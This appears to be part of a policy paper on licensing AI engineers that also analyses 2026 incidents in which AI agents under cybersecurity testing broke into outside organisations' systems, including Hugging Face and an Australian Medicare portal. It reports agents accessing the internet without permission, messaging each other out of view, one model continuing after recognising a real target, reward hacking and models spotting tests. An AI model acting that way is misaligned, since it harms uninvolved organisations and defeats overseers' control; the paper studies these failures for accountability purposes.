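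A neural network, the kind of model behind modern AI, is a smooth mathematical function that learns a pattern from data. Its results on a sample are therefore some guide to how it will do on similar cases. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 cases drawn at random, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent.

This works much better for a model that sorts X-rays than for one that writes programs or acts on its own. Choi accepts that models often do worse in real use than in tests, that attackers can make them behave strangely, and that generated content is much harder to check than a classification. A frontier developer's hardest safety decisions mostly involve systems that generate content and act.

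Sharma takes Choi to be sceptical because AI is young and has no agreed standards, and replies that these are "the very reasons for professionalization". She thinks engineers would agree on standards faster if a profession obliged them to. This answers part of Choi's case, but not his doubt about whether society depends on AI. Sharma also says courts will not apply the customary standard to a field without formal licensing, and cites a 1992 American ruling that links malpractice to licensing. Choi replies that historically a licence has been neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

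The early history of medicine supports Choi on that point. In an 1876 Vermont case that Sharma cites, the test was the ordinary skill of the average doctor in the same neighbourhood. Courts also judged each doctor by the rules of his own school of medicine rather than those of a rival school. American courts held doctors to a professional standard well before doctors agreed on how to treat patients.

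Sharma is right that organisation raised the quality of medicine. By one estimate she quotes, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-nineteenth century could not write. Later reformers tightened entry and training, but they also had new facts to teach. Sharma describes surgeons who picked up a dropped instrument and carried on without sterilising it again. An examiner could fail a student for that only after researchers had shown why it was dangerous.

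Boiler-making shows how organisation and knowledge can work together. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state wrote rules for boilers, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states adopted. The engineers who wrote it had to organise to agree on the rules, as Sharma would expect, but they could also test steel plate by heating and stretching it until it failed. Texas began licensing engineers only in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed almost 300 people. By then its examiners had two decades of published codes to draw on.

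A profession for AI engineers could probably do what the boiler engineers did wherever there is an equivalent of testing steel. It could make firms share results, choose among several adequate methods and stop using bad ones. But it could not agree on a reliable way to predict a new model's behaviour until somebody found one. Courts may also become less willing to defer to what a profession has agreed, and doctors are beginning to lose the protection that AI engineers would be seeking from such deference. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, revised its approach to medicine in 2024 to rely less on customary practice and more on reasonable care.

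### What specialists agree on in 2026

An examination could already test some of what AI engineers do. They agree that a team must keep its test data separate from its training data, and that overall accuracy can mislead when a model is meant to detect something rare. If ten of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that classifies them all as healthy is 99 per cent accurate but misses every ill patient. The network security that the approval case calls for is also well established.

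AI work also has published standards for managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep records. A 2025 companion standard covers the bodies that certify organisations against it. The American government's AI Risk Management Framework gives voluntary guidance on similar matters. An examiner could test knowledge of ISO/IEC 42001 or the American framework. But a firm can follow both and still not know whether its new model is safe to release, because neither sets a limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be.

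Technical standards are less advanced. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for standards to support the EU AI Act, and the European Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing some of the Act's duties. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI lists several ways to test a frontier model but does not define a passing result. The methods include question sets, attacks by expert testers, and trials that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model.

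Specialists disagree most about what a good test result proves. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large international group of experts, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of them. Some researchers hope to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that record may be incomplete, and changes in training could make it less informative. Others want developers to write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have used such arguments for decades, but AI has no accepted rule for how strong the evidence must be.

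A board could therefore examine whether an engineer had run a test properly, but it could judge much less reliably whether she had drawn the right conclusion about a release. An examiner who accepted only one conclusion would be marking candidates on whether they shared his opinion. California's officials will face a similar difficulty when they write SB 813's criteria for auditors, although they can accept more than one method.

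The syllabus would also go out of date, some parts faster than others. NCEES generally updates its civil engineering outline every five to seven years, according to ENR, a construction magazine. If a board had spent five years preparing an AI outline in use today, it would have started before ChatGPT existed. Company rules change even faster. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023 and replaced it with a substantially different version 13 months later. By contrast, the statistics of sampling have barely changed in decades. A board could keep such subjects in a fixed paper and test candidates on current systems in a short practical exam that it rewrote every year.

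### When the tool can pass the test

A newer problem affects even the settled parts of the syllabus, because AI models may be able to pass an examination in them. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that its GPT-4 model scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar examination. Eric Martínez (2024) later calculated that it would have ranked below the 69th percentile of people who sat the July examination, but the score was still a comfortable pass.

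Tests for engineers have proved no harder for AI models. Since early 2024 Anthropic has given applicants for some engineering jobs a take-home test in making a program run faster on a simulated computer chip. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, wrote in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4 had beaten most applicants in the same time, and that its successor, Opus 4.5, had matched the best. He had to redesign the test more than once. People could still beat the models with unlimited time, but no licensing examination allows that.

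AI also writes much of the code at the companies that develop it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems in May. In April 2025 Google's chief executive said that well over 30 per cent of its new code involved engineers accepting AI suggestions. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies count different things. The share of code written by AI is also weak evidence of who made the important decisions. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025, more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to AI.

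These facts may mean that a technical test now certifies what the AI tool can do rather than what the candidate can do. Suppose an AI system scores 85 on an examination with a pass mark of 70. If candidates may use the system, anyone who can copy its answers will pass. If they may not, the examination will test a skill they seldom use at work. If so, a licence should give less weight to technique and more to judgement.

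On the opposite reading, technique matters more than before, because someone must be able to check what the tool produces. In the approval case, an AI agent might report that the package server has no route to the internet after trying only the obvious ones. The engineer can't tell that the report is incomplete unless she knows which routes the agent left out.

Better tools do not necessarily make such checking less important. Suppose a firm's engineers write 1,000 code changes a month, 2 per cent of which contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 75 per cent of the faults. Five of the 20 faults get through. An AI system then writes 2,000 changes a month with half the fault rate, which again makes 20 faults. If the same reviewers have half as long for each change and catch only 50 per cent of the faults, ten get through.

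People may also lose the skill they need to check AI output, or never acquire it. In an experiment published by Anthropic in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without one, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults. A study of doctors at four Polish clinics provides weaker evidence of the same effect. After the clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

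These results favour the second reading, but neither study tested whether engineers who do well in an examination are better at checking AI's work. A board could test this by giving engineers a technical examination without AI, then asking them to review 200 changes written by an AI system, 40 of which contain a serious fault. The engineers would have the AI reviewing tools they use at work, and the board would also run those tools without the engineers.

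If the tools found 32 faults alone and 33 with either strong or weak engineers, the examination would be measuring something that no longer helped. If strong engineers raised the total to 38 and weak ones only to 33, the strong engineers would miss two faults instead of seven, and the examination would be worth keeping. The faults should come from real projects, because those that researchers plant may be easier to spot. The board would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of tools, since an examination that was useful one year might not be useful two years later.

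## What kind of failure recent AI incidents show

Between April and July 2026, AI models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing got into the computer systems of several outside organisations without permission. Investigators have examined two older cases in more depth: the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car, and an Australian benefits scheme that demanded money people did not owe. In each case someone set up a system, approved its use or dealt with a warning, so the cases give some evidence about which kind of licence might have helped.

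### A rule for sorting the cases

Several people can fail in different ways in one incident, so the rule applies to each decision separately. If an honest and competent replacement with the same information and authority would probably have decided the same way, the failure lies with the organisation. The psychologist James Reason recommended a similar "substitution test" to accident investigators in 1997.

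If the replacement would have done better, the failure lies with the person, and its type depends on what she knew at the time:

- Character: she knew what she ought to do and did not do it, or she hid what had happened.
- Technique: she lacked knowledge or skill that specialists agree on and an examiner could test.
- Judgement: she had the facts and the skill, no rule settled the matter, and she weighed it badly.

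A licence might have helped if it would have covered her and if its tests or duties dealt with that kind of fault.

This rule tends to assign too many failures to organisations. Companies rarely publish what a particular employee knew, and without that information nobody can tell whether someone else in the same job would have done better. The classifications below are therefore provisional.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

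On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic began reviewing old records of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the environment. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company noticed until July. In six test runs, models got into the systems of three real organisations, and in the worst case they reached several hundred rows of live data.

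Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic does not say who configured the network, who approved the tests or whether anyone was responsible for checking the connection. It accepts that either company could have made the incidents less likely by testing every route to the internet beforehand or by watching the logs, both of which network specialists know how to do. If an engineer was assigned the check and did it badly, the failure was one of technique. If each company left the check to the other, the failure was organisational, and a different engineer would probably have missed the problem too. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding, which makes the organisational explanation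 more likely.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Another reading puts more of the blame on the models, because one of them carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real company. Nobody knows a reliable way to prevent that, so no examination could have required engineers to know one.

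A technical licence would have done little if nobody had the task of checking. Sharma's rule that one person answers for everything they approve might have done more, especially if it covered a supplier's equipment. A clean record would not have helped to choose that person. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that only six, or about one in 23,500, had reached a real organisation's systems, so an engineer could have approved thousands of runs on a badly configured network before anything went wrong.

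### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had several chances to intervene before that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

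In early July the agents caused an outage on an internal system. The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed. The OpenAI leaders in charge of the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand how significant it was.

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed the link on 21 July.

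The decision of 27 June looks like a failure of judgement, because the on-call staff had a warning and interpreted it themselves. But they may not have known what the other team had seen in May, and without that knowledge a careful person in their place might also have let the test continue. OpenAI has not published what they knew. The decision to restart in July is more clearly an organisational failure, because OpenAI admits that important information had not reached the people in charge.

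OpenAI described the early warnings slightly differently in two accounts published on the same day. In the technical report, it concedes that some of the warnings "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it says "should have" instead, and only that wording clearly admits a fault.

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI also blames its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks in ways their developers never intended. Researchers have known about this problem for at least a decade, and OpenAI was already trying to prevent it. A technical examination would therefore have tested OpenAI's engineers on a problem they knew about but could not reliably fix.

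OpenAI could have watched the tests more closely. It already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The comparison is generous if that version includes improvements made with hindsight. OpenAI also does not give the number of false alarms.

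A licence that tested on-call staff on simulated incidents might have helped on 27 June. OpenAI has instead introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. The 30-minute rule replaces some of the judgement with technique, because staff need to diagnose an alert quickly, but they also need the character to pause expensive work when they cannot.

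### The delay over the Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicine. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government was angrier about how long OpenAI took to report the incident.

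OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI did not know about the incident for much of that time, but its security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The email went to a public mailbox that agency staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the incident for another nine days.

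OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is plausible, since its review covered billions of test and training runs. But within three days of finding its own incidents, Anthropic tried to warn the organisations its models had broken into, and OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised at a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learnt that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This was most likely a failure of judgement, in which OpenAI gave too much weight to being certain and too little to the agency's need to protect itself.

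But the delay could also have been a failure of character. OpenAI had more to gain from silence about the Medicare incident, because nobody in Australia had noticed it, whereas Hugging Face had already made its attack public. If someone delayed the email to avoid bad publicity, that was dishonest. However, OpenAI did eventually report something the government might never have discovered, which counts against this reading. OpenAI's internal messages from those 29 days could probably settle the matter. The Australian government has reviewed the incident but published only the review's 18 recommendations, not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

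Despite that headline, the review recommended only that the government "consider" making companies report AI safety incidents within a set time. Companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. A deadline would address both readings, because it would leave less to judgement and make deliberate delay an offence. A licence would mainly add a named person responsible for meeting the deadline.

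### A release that OpenAI held back

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its developers had authorised. Testers found the problem, and someone with enough authority decided it mattered more than the launch. Given what OpenAI knew, the decision seems sound even if the model would have done no harm.

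But the postponement is weak evidence of unusually good character or judgement. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August, and Australia's prime minister had publicly criticised the company days before. An ordinary manager might have postponed a release under that pressure. It is also unclear from the press reports who first objected. If an engineer's refusal stopped the launch, the case supports giving engineers the power to stop launches. If executives acted on their lawyers' advice, it supports putting the duty on the firm.

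### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

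Uber prohibited operators from using phones while driving, so under the sorting rule the operator's failure was one of character. A replacement who obeyed the phone ban might still have been looking elsewhere, because people who supervise a machine that rarely needs them tend to stop paying attention. Uber had made such inattention more dangerous in late 2017 by reducing the crew from two people to one. It also rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera that faced the operator.

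Uber's engineers had also made a technical mistake. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its software did not account for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. A practical examination could have included such a case.

The operator had an ordinary driving licence and Uber's own training, but neither showed how she would behave after hours of watching a car drive itself. Regular checks of the recordings would have been better evidence, much as teachers' notes on repeated bad conduct predicted later disciplinary action against doctors. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, warned executives by email that its test cars were often in collisions and that some operators were poorly trained. He had the integrity to object but could not stop the tests. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber,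 but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated calculation, with no machine learning, to look for benefit recipients it had overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, often divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights, although the law based benefits on what the person earned in each fortnight.

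Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The calculation would show her earning $500 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully declared no income. She could then receive a demand for money she did not owe. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way.

A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to ministers in 2015 indicated that no new legislation was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and officials never asked the firm to finalise it. Holmes wrote that things had gone wrong through "venality, incompetence and cowardice". Venality and cowardice are failures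 of character. Under the sorting rule, carrying on after a clear legal warning was also a failure of character.

A competing explanation is that the failure was organisational, because ministers wanted the savings and senior officials did not welcome objections. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme, repeatedly warned her superiors in 2017 that it was unfair, but they kept it running. Some of those involved were licensed lawyers. Their licences did not prevent the harm, but they allowed the Commission to refer material to the body that disciplines lawyers in Canberra, in addition to the police and the anti-corruption commission.

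| Case | Decision | Likely failure | Basis that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Running them without confirming that the network was sealed | Organisation, possibly technique | A named person who signs for the whole set-up, with a practical test of network skills |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 27 June | Letting the test continue after an alert | Judgement, unless staff lacked earlier warnings | Simulated incidents and a rule on when to pause |
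| OpenAI and Hugging Face, early July | Resuming the tests | Organisation | A duty on the firm to pass on warnings |
| The Medicare portal | Waiting at least 29 days to notify | Judgement, possibly character | A legal deadline and a named person responsible for it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelving the release | None apparent | None needed |
| Uber's operator | Watching a phone instead of the road | Character | Supervised practice and regular checks of recordings |
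| Uber's managers | Using one operator and rarely checking recordings | Organisation | Safety duties on the firm and its executives |
| Robodebt | Continuing despite legal warnings | Character | Personal duties to disclose legal advice, with discipline for breaches |

### Limits of the sample

The number of rows of each kind is not a good reason for AI licences to test character and judgement more than technique, because the cases are not a representative sample. Three were chosen for their detailed company disclosures, two for their thorough investigations and one because a firm held back.

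Published incidents probably understate failures of character, because dishonest people try to prevent publication. Suppose 25 of 100 incidents involved a failure of character, and firms disclosed 20 per cent of those but 80 per cent of the rest. The public would see five incidents involving character and 60 others, so character would seem to explain about 8 per cent of incidents instead of 25 per cent.

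Companies also control much of the evidence about their own mistakes. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited the period they studied to 7–13 July. The warnings in May and June and the incident on 5 July came earlier, so OpenAI remains almost the only source on its staff's most important decisions.

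Hindsight makes those decisions look worse, as it did for Caplan's anaesthetists, because anyone who reads about the 27 June alert already knows what happened in July. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts the on-call staff had correctly dismissed that month. If they had dismissed 200, letting the test continue was far more reasonable than if the 27 June alert was the only one.

Public databases do little to fill these gaps. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, attributes the incidents to a malfunction caused by badly configured test environments, but does not discuss who configured them. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists a $439,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained invented references. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and refunded part of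 the fee. Its consultants may not have known that AI models invent references, which would be a failure of technique, or they may have known and not bothered to check, which would be a failure of character.

In another case, a contractor for an Australian state agency put data on flood victims into ChatGPT, possibly affecting up to 3,000 people. The AI Incident Database names OpenAI as the system's developer and deployer, although the agency's contractor made the mistake.

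### What incident reports would have to record

To sort these failures properly, an investigator would need the following for each important decision:

- the role of the person who made it, and that person's training and experience in the task
- what the person knew at the time, with the original messages and alerts
- which rules applied and what they left open
- who could have stopped the work, and what deadlines or other pressures they faced
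- whether anyone objected, and what happened next
- how often staff had faced similar warnings, and how those turned out

Firms should also report near misses and decisions to hold back, or researchers will have nothing to compare the failures with.

An outside investigator would need to choose which period and documents to examine. METR itself has called for independent root cause investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on a forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wants AI companies to give outsiders the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. The NTSB can subpoena documents, so its investigators could look at both the Uber operator's behaviour and the company's decisions over the previous months.

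People may be less candid if they could lose their licence over their answers. Anthropic conducted a "blameless" review, a common practice in engineering, meant to prevent a repeat rather than to find someone to punish. American law similarly bars people from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A licensing board, however, would have to decide whether a particular engineer was at fault. It could gather its own evidence for disciplinary cases and leave the safety investigation to a separate body. American aviation divides the work this way between the NTSB and the regulator that licenses pilots.
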